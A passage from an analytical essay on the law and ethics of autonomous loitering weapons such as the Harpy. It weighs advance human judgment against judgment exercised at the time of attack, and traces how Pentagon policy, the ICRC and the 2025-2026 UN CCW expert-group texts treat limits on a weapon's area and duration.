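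A crew that has a Harop with a reliable data link would need a good reason to send a fire-and-forget Harpy into an area with civilians, because the Harop's operator can call off the dive. Heavy jamming could be such a reason, since it might leave the operator unable to do so. The legal case for an unwatched weapon is therefore strongest where communication is impossible and nobody can correct a mistake.

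### Rules, standards and cases nobody foresaw

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule because it settles in advance what drivers may do, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because somebody must still decide what is reasonable in each case. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow defined the difference by whether the law gets its content before or after people act.

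Proportionality is a standard, but launching a Harpy replaces it with a rule for the whole flight. The weapon's settings are that rule, such as "dive on any listed signal inside this boundary before 04:00".

Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when many similar cases will come up. He had courts and regulators in mind, but the argument fits the Harpy, which attacks radars, fairly well. Radars in open desert are alike in every way that matters for a strike, so one careful decision can cover them all. In a town, who is nearby varies from radar to radar and hour to hour, so a decision about one radar is little help in deciding about the next.

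Kaplow also pointed out that a rule need not be simple. A crew could exclude every hospital, school and block of flats on the map, and set different hours for different streets. But somebody has to think of each exception, and the weapon has to be able to apply it.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why nobody can complete such a list. People who make rules do not know every combination of facts that will arise, and they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. Hart's example is a ban on vehicles in a park. The rule-makers were thinking of cars when they wrote it, but then a child brought an electric toy car. More information about the toy would not tell them whether they had meant to ban it. Until they choose between quiet in the park and children's play, there is no decision to apply.

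Better intelligence helps a Harpy crew when they lack facts, but it may not help when their aims are undecided. A commander may know that displaced families use a certain road without ever having decided how much risk to them is acceptable in order to attack one radar when the planned air raid is running late.

Hart held that legal systems need both rules that people can apply without asking anyone and questions left open until a real case comes up. Because he accepted the need for such rules, his argument does not show that a strike on a warship's radar in mid-ocean needs a new decision, though it does show that a crew cannot have judged a situation it did not think of.

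### The argument that discretion must be exercised at the time

The fullest argument against advance judgment comes from Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*. They apply administrative law, the law that governs how officials use their power. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented the argument to a UN meeting of experts. It runs roughly like this:

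1. Modern war resembles government. Powerful armies often fight armed groups in places where no state can protect the civilians, so the attacker decides their fate much as an official would.
2. Officials with this kind of power must consider each case on its own facts. They may not bind their discretion in advance.
3. The duty of "constant care" in Article 57 therefore requires people to exercise discretion throughout an attack, until the last moment before firing.
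4. An autonomous weapon has no discretion, because it cannot reflect on its own reasoning. It follows a program.
5. Whoever launches one therefore binds their discretion for the rest of the attack.

Lieblich concludes that humans must make the final targeting decisions when human lives are at stake. He gives two grounds for premise 2. Considering someone's case shows respect for that person, and officials who keep adjusting make better decisions in the long run, because nobody can foresee complicated situations. He cites Hart on the limits of foresight. The argument does not depend on showing that autonomous weapons kill more civilians, and would still apply if the weapons performed reasonably well.

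Premise 1 is weakest for weapons that hunt radars. Armed groups rarely have air-defence radars, so the Harpy is usually used against another state. When India reportedly sent Harpys against Pakistani radars in May 2025, the civilians below had their own government and army. Lieblich could instead rely on a more general argument, that a state may not treat foreign civilians in a way it would never treat its own. That is plausible, but on this argument war looks less like government and more like an ordinary case of owing strangers some respect.

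One of the cases Lieblich cites for premise 2 supports it less than it appears to. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each and applied for an investment grant. The ministry refused because its policy excluded items that cost less than £25, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said that an authority may follow a policy precise enough to call a rule, provided that it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Administrative law therefore allows officials to decide in advance, as long as they stay open to exceptions. A fire-and-forget Harpy still fails this test because nobody can send it new information for up to nine hours, but a weapon whose operator can call it off would probably pass.

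Soldiers also act on judgments that other people made earlier. The philosopher Joseph Raz described an order as a reason that excludes other reasons, so the person who receives it acts without weighing the case again. If lawyers and commanders have approved a target, a gunner does not repeat their assessment before firing. This casts doubt on premise 3, because the law evidently does not expect everyone in an attack to exercise full discretion until the end. But a soldier must still refuse a manifestly unlawful order. A gunner who sees children at the target can stop without knowing any administrative law, and a Harpy has no comparable ability.

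Lieblich anticipates the reply that the weapon carries out the discretion of its programmers or its commander. He answers that the programmers exercised their discretion at the wrong time. He also argues that a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not exercised discretion over it, while a weapon the commander can predict exactly must be too simple to satisfy the law's complex standards. The last claim is unconvincing for an empty stretch of sea, where a simple weapon can satisfy the law because there is so little to judge. Lieblich doubts that such settings are common enough today to matter much, but they are probably more common in naval and air warfare than in the conflicts he has in mind.

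Another proposal is to have the weapon hold fire in situations too complex for it. Lieblich replies that recognising a complex situation itself requires discretion. This is true of subtle cases, but a weapon can follow a crude rule such as "abort if anything warm is within 50 metres" without discretion.

Lieblich responds to the comparison with artillery by arguing that too little can change while a shell is in the air to matter, but this does not apply to a cruise missile that flies for two hours. He argues more convincingly that commanders know a landmine has no discretion and allow for that, whereas with an apparently intelligent weapon they are tempted to rely on discretion it does not have.

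*Programmed to Obey* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, so people can do better than the law requires, for instance by sparing someone they could lawfully kill. The paper argues that this ability is valuable and counts against autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey the law more reliably than humans do. A crew can show restraint in advance by setting stricter limits than the law demands, but it can't choose to spare a particular person it will never know about.

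### The case for binding oneself in advance

People in combat are tired, frightened and short of time, and armies write rules of engagement partly so that soldiers do not have to improvise. Schmitt and Thurnher give two examples of bad judgment on the spot. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The official investigators said that stress and the unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. In April 1994 American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown past for a close look and mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi aircraft.

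In both examples, people chose to shoot at something they should have left alone, which shows that a human decision is no guarantee against mistakes. An operator who can only call off a Harpy's dive cannot make that particular mistake, because the weapon attacks nothing outside its signal library. Bad judgment by this operator would mean failing to notice a family near the target or aborting a useful strike. The examples therefore count against relying on a person instead of limits, but much less against adding a person to the limits, which is what supporters of the weak claim usually want. However, a commander who trusts the operator to catch mistakes may set looser limits.

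*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for judging in advance. Devitt starts from advance care directives, the documents in which patients say which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. A military "advance control directive" would set out what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it.

A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. The team would do much of the work in simulations that run at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speeding up a long patrol on which almost nothing happens. Devitt suggests that the directive include the system's vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which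 function, and records for a later review.

A directive like this could improve on typing three settings into a Harpy. A crew could simulate a nine-hour mission hundreds of times, with people arriving at random. In the earlier village example, someone would be at the well in about 12 of every 100 strikes made two hours after launch. The commander would then have to accept or reject that risk knowingly, and investigators could later see that decision.

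Devitt ties responsibility to three conditions. The commander must be free to refuse, must know the relevant facts, and must be capable of the task, which includes reasoning about probabilities. A commander who signs after hearing only part of the evidence does not meet them. Devitt argues that if a weapon is justified, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

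Devitt reports plenty of evidence that advance care directives have had disappointing results in medicine. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every combination of illness and treatment beforehand is very hard. Devitt says anyone who wants to send autonomous systems into confusing conflicts should take this seriously, but adds that machines are easier to restrict than illnesses and will not change their minds about the agreement.

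The comparison has two further weaknesses. Doctors and relatives can interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, but nobody is there to interpret a Harpy's instructions. Patients also decide about their own bodies. Devitt considers the objection that commanders do not put themselves at risk in the same way and replies that they risk legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. That is true, but the people near the radar risk their lives without having agreed to it.

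Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Meaningful Human Command*, make a related case for replacing "control" with "command". They build on mission command, an approach that many Western armies profess, in which a leader sets the intent, the constraints and the acceptable risk and leaves the details to subordinates. The leader cannot foresee these details and relies on a person on the spot to decide them well, so mission command is not a model for judging in advance. A Harpy crew also sets constraints, but no person makes the decisions that remain after launch. Hepworth and colleagues themselves think that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

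### A family beside the radar

Suppose that an hour before launching a Harpy, a crew photographs an empty farm building beside a track where mobile radars have parked before. The commander knows that families fleeing the fighting use the track. On average, one stops at the building every two days and stays for several days. The commander accepts the risk, and the crew launches. Two hours and 10 minutes into the flight, a family of five shelters in the building. Later a radar truck parks against the wall and starts transmitting. Three hours into the flight, the Harpy hits the truck and kills all five members of the family.

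The strike comes four hours after the photograph. Families arrive once every 48 hours on average, so the chance that one has moved in by then is 1 − exp(−4/48), or about 8 percent. For families of five, the expected toll of a strike at this spot is 0.4 deaths.

| Question | Who answered it |
|---|---|
| Are radars of this type military objectives? | The commander, before launch |
| Which signals show that such a radar is transmitting? | Intelligence staff, before the mission |
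| Is a radar worth an 8 percent chance of killing a family here? | The commander, before launch |
| Does this signal match the library? | The weapon's software, at three hours |
| Is this radar worth the lives of these five people? | Nobody |

Under Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, the launch was lawful if 0.4 expected deaths were not excessive relative to the military advantage of attacking the radar, and if no better precaution was feasible. The five actual deaths do not affect whether the launch was lawful.

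The ICRC's answer is harder to predict. The family's arrival was reasonably foreseeable, so the crew had to account for it. The ICRC does not say in its position paper whether that means weighting the harm by the 8 percent chance that the family would be there or ensuring the strike would be lawful even if they were. If the strike must be lawful even with the family there, a crew that thinks five deaths excessive would have to exclude the building. The ICRC's proposal to confine these weapons to places without civilians would probably rule out the launch anyway.

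Lieblich and Benvenisti hold that the commander did wrong at launch by giving up the chance to consider whoever might be in the building, and that this would have been just as wrong if the building had stayed empty.

The commander made a judgment about context, perhaps a careful one, but it was about what tends to happen at this building, not about this strike with these people inside. An operator with a live camera would have had a chance to judge the strike itself, although a camera that arrived after the family had gone indoors might have shown only a truck and a wall.

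Schmitt and Thurnher say that the humans who launch an autonomous weapon "remain fully responsible" for obeying the proportionality rule. If the commander obeyed it, there is no crime to punish, just as there may be none after a lawful air strike that kills civilians. In any case, Additional Protocol I treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker launches it knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, and someone who foresees an 8 percent chance does not know that. The commander would still have to explain the decision to superiors and perhaps to the family's relatives.

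Small changes to the story would put somebody at fault:

| Change to the story | Where the fault would probably lie |
|---|---|
| The commander never asked whether anyone used the building | With the commander, for poor verification |
| Intelligence staff knew about the families but told nobody | With the staff |
| A Harop with a reliable link was available at no extra risk or military cost | With the commander, for the choice of weapon |
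| Headquarters learned of the family after 2 hours and 30 minutes but could not reach the weapon | With whoever chose a weapon without a link, if a better one was available |
| The weapon had strayed outside its area because of a known defect | With those who knew and let the crew use it |

Investigators would need records to tell these cases apart, and a directive like Devitt's would help with most of them. In the original story, the records would show that the commander understood and accepted the risk, and that there was no point at which anyone could have learned the family was there and stopped the strike.

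## How military rules and draft treaty texts use the limits

When the Harpy killed the family at the farm building, it was inside its area and time limits and had found a listed signal. The weapon worked as designed, but its limits no longer fitted the situation. Rules for these weapons therefore have to cover both a weapon that goes outside its limits and one that stays within limits that are out of date. The rules and drafts that governments have produced so far are fairly clear about the first case but much vaguer about the second.

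### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed that revision as the latest in March 2026.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match what its commander and operator intend, and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), a weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before it continues. The 2012 version mentioned only a time frame, and the 2023 version added the area limit.

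A fire-and-forget Harpy could probably comply, because it can end an engagement without a data link by destroying itself if it finds no target in time.

Under the directive, the limits are whatever the commander intends, so a weapon meant to search 3,000 km² for nine hours complies if it does so. The clause guards against malfunctions but not against a commander who sets careless limits, although the law of war still applies to that commander. It would not have helped the family, since the strike happened where and when the commander intended. A commander could make the absence of civilians one of the "operational constraints", but only for a weapon that can detect civilians.

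The directive has other safeguards besides the limits. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers must test the weapon realistically, and again if machine learning changes how it operates. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

But the US government treats "appropriate" as a flexible word. In its view, human judgment can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't have to include manual control of it. People can make all of those decisions before launch. The directive adds other safeguards to the limits, but all of them could be complete before a Harpy is launched, which a defender of the strong claim could accept.

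### What the ICRC wants in a treaty

The ICRC has called for new binding rules since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand and predict, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, only where no civilians are present, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

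This is the weak claim written as a legal rule. The limits enable a person to judge a specific attack, and the supervisor is there in case the limits stop fitting the situation.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests wording for two of these rules. One would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The phrase about presence, proximity and contact closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

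The other would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The concern, as with the pick-up trucks in SIPRI's exercise, is that an object's use may change after the weapon is launched. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Neither an area limit nor a time limit can rule out such a change. The restriction addresses it, but does not address changes around the target.

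### From the 2023 report to the 2025 draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN expert group's 2023 report recommends that states limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The report recommends this only "when necessary", so each state can decide when the limits are needed. The same short list of measures includes training for operators, but no duty to react if the limits stop fitting the situation.

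The group then received a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states work on a text without first agreeing whether it would become a treaty. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS went well beyond the 2023 list. Under it, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures that include these:

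- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
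- It operates only inside a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

The limits here are one safeguard among several, and their stated purpose is to let people anticipate and control the effects. A nine-hour limit over a town would still be a time limit, but it would hardly serve that purpose. A separate clause would prohibit using autonomous weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires "in the circumstances of their use". That clause comes close to making premise 4 a condition for launching.

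The draft is weaker on what happens after launch. The "and/or" means that a Harpy with a self-destruct mechanism would meet the draft's requirements even though nobody can call it off. The clause on mission parameters sensibly guards against a weapon that widens its own search area. But if nobody can reach the weapon, the clause also keeps the old limits in force after they no longer make sense.

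### Whether a decision before launch is enough

The group met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript of the debate on 1 September, when delegates came very close to arguing about the strong claim.

The chair, from the Netherlands, had proposed that humans could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that the determination "could become a substitute for the control rather than the reason for it". A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no means of constraining the weapon afterwards. Norway also read the wording as suggesting that a decision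 before activation is enough. It accepted that this is sometimes true, but pointed out that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Ecuador said that a prior human evaluation alone is not enough.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this could not work for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which its operator can no longer stop the attack, and that an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to abort it.

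Singapore's objection is strong for missile defence but much weaker for a weapon that searches for hours. Norway's interpretation of the Irish wording covers both cases. It requires that people be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one. A missile-defence gun whose targets are seconds away would meet this requirement easily, but a fire-and-forget Harpy would have trouble meeting it for most of its flight.

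Israel, where IAI builds the Harpy, took nearly the opposite view. It said people can exercise judgment through design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. It wanted to delete the condition that humans determine beforehand that the use will be lawful, because readers might think it requires a human determination for each use. The paragraph would then have required only that the use comply with the law.

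As a compromise on the gap between judgment and effect, the United States proposed measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible". It holds that humanitarian law always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects and measures to limit civilian harm. Limits on area and duration are examples of such measures, while intervening after launch is not always feasible.

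This proposal at least accounts for limits going out of date. But where communication is impossible, the duty to intervene might require nothing. The duty's effect would depend largely on whether a state must consider feasibility when it chooses the weapon or only once the weapon is in the air.

### The argument over the list

Delegates also disagreed about whether the limits should be compulsory. China wanted to keep the limit on types of target but drop those on duration, geographical scope and scale, which it considered too restrictive for the variety of battlefields. Israel wanted the whole list presented as examples to use "where appropriate". Australia could not accept wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as obligations that all had to be met together.

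Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" might make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC similarly argued that the measures were already a minimum and set no particular size or duration. Its argument is persuasive, because a state that must restrict the area but may choose any area has given up very little.

The chair had also deleted the number of engagements from the list. Denmark welcomed this, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC were among those who wanted it restored. Norway conceded that "scale of operation" already covered it, but thought that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of strikes was a very practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with the commander's intent. A limit on engagements would matter for a reusable drone with several munitions, which could otherwise go on attacking under a decision made hours earlier, but would change nothing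 for a Harpy, which has a single warhead.

### What the final report kept

On 3 September the chair circulated another draft. A second United Nations transcript records the explanation that one of the control measures was now "in essence" in line with the 2023 report, with some clarification to make it operational. Delegates adopted the final report early on 5 September, but it is dated 4 September because the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late without missing a deadline.

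The final report has the document number CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari, quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon but not its clause on limits. Human Rights Watch lists what states cut but does not quote the clause either. Whether the limits survived is therefore an inference from the last drafts and debates:

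| Text | Target types, duration and area | Number of engagements | Restriction to military objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 report | Yes | No, only "scale" | No |
| December 2025 draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 draft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chair's proposal, 1 September 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Final report, September 2026 | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |

The chair's comparison with the 2023 report is the best evidence that the three limits survived. The lettering of the paragraphs also suggests they did. The clause on mission parameters moved from (c) to (d) when the chair split the paragraph on the chain of command in two. Turkey still called that clause (d) on the evening of 4 September, so the limits could still have been at (c). Human Rights Watch does not mention the limits among the losses, but that is weaker evidence.

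It does report other cuts. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the weapons' design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and that states narrowed it from international law as a whole to humanitarian law only. The chair's description was slightly broader, referring to international law "applicable in armed conflict".

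The loss of the clause on predictability and reliability affects the limits directly, because a commander can't choose a sensible area for a weapon without knowing how it behaves there. In August the ICRC had defended the clause as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. According to the chair, the final report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement partly overlaps with the lost clause but gives engineers less specific instructions.

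The July draft had already dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature. The earlier December draft had used the vaguer term "military objects", which the ICRC counted as the same restriction. The ICRC asked for it again in its working paper and on 1 September, apparently without success. Without the restriction, the text would not rule out a weapon that searches for and attacks pick-up trucks that fighters happen to be using.

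Before the adoption, Turkey put on record its understanding that the clause on mission parameters still allows a weapon to act within parameters authorised beforehand. It gave self-protection and navigation as examples, according to the United Nations transcript. This reading seems fair, since a rule against changing the parameters permits acting within them, but it does not settle what people must do when parameters that were reasonable at launch no longer are. Turkey also stated that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard.

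### The November conference

According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries agreed on the September text. Far fewer agreed that it should lead to a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called an earlier draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiating. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus, so this majority could not start negotiations by itself.

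The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, records the main positions. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted states to choose their own forms of human control. It supported a new mandate but wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

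The European states took different positions. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Britain praised the report and asked for a new mandate to build on it, but did not call for a treaty. In the expert group, Belgium had treated the text as a basis for stronger rules, while France said it already contained the core of what was needed.

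日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that states at the conference reached a compromise on 20 November to let the expert group continue drafting rules until 2028. They did not agree to negotiate a new protocol and left the group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. The United States, like Russia, had opposed a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law was enough.

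No treaty yet specifically requires a state to limit the area or duration of an autonomous attack. Humanitarian law may require such limits in a particular case, and a state's own policy may require them in every case, as the American directive does.

### Why none of the texts has a number

The directive, the ICRC's proposals, the 2023 report and the December 2025 draft do not set numerical limits on area or duration. The final report is very unlikely to include them, since nobody proposed any in the debate on 1 September. States did agree on numbers for self-destructing mines, so they do not oppose numerical limits in principle.

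There is a strong case against applying the same area and time limits to every weapon. Suppose a treaty allowed a weapon to search at most 20 km² for at most one hour. A circle of that size has a radius of about 2.5 km, so a warship travelling at 30 knots could get from the centre to the edge in less than three minutes. The area limit would make the weapon almost useless against moving ships, even on an otherwise empty ocean. In a city with 10,000 people per km², the same area would contain 200,000 people. The one-hour limit would also force a ship's missile-defence gun to switch off when the ship might still need it, even though the gun covers only its immediate surroundings.

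Separate figures for sea, desert and city would make more sense, but somebody would still have to decide which figure applied, since a strait can be full of ferries and a desert can contain a refugee camp. Commanders might also treat a legal maximum as permission and stop asking whether a smaller area was necessary. The United States objects that humanitarian law does not impose time limits in the abstract, which is somewhat persuasive here because an hour can be much too long in one place and needlessly short in another.

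Without a specific number, however, it is hard to say when anyone has broken the rule. A state can "limit the duration" to nine hours or nine days. This flexibility is less of a problem in a national policy like the Pentagon's, because American officials can check the settings and discipline a commander who chose them badly. Enemies cannot inspect each other's records, and wreckage may not show which area the crew had set on the weapon.

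Even a clear cap on search area, such as 20 km², would be difficult to enforce unless the attacker kept records and let somebody examine them, because a crew types in the area before each launch and can enter a different one next time. The timer in a mine is easier to check because it is part of the hardware, so engineers can test a batch and see how many mines fail.

Numerical limits would work better for properties that vary less from place to place. The December draft accepts a self-destruct mechanism but, unlike the mine protocol's rules for anti-personnel mines, sets no maximum failure rate. States could agree on such a rate for loitering munitions without deciding how large a search area should be in a desert. Norway's suggestion could also be written as a number, such as one strike per authorisation.

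A legal duty to keep records like those in Devitt's directive may be more realistic than a cap on area and duration. The crew would have to write down the boundary, the time limit, when someone last looked at the area and why they expected the information to stay accurate. A commander could still choose nine hours over a town, but would have to give reasons in writing before the launch. The December draft requires states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, but it does not require them to record any of this.
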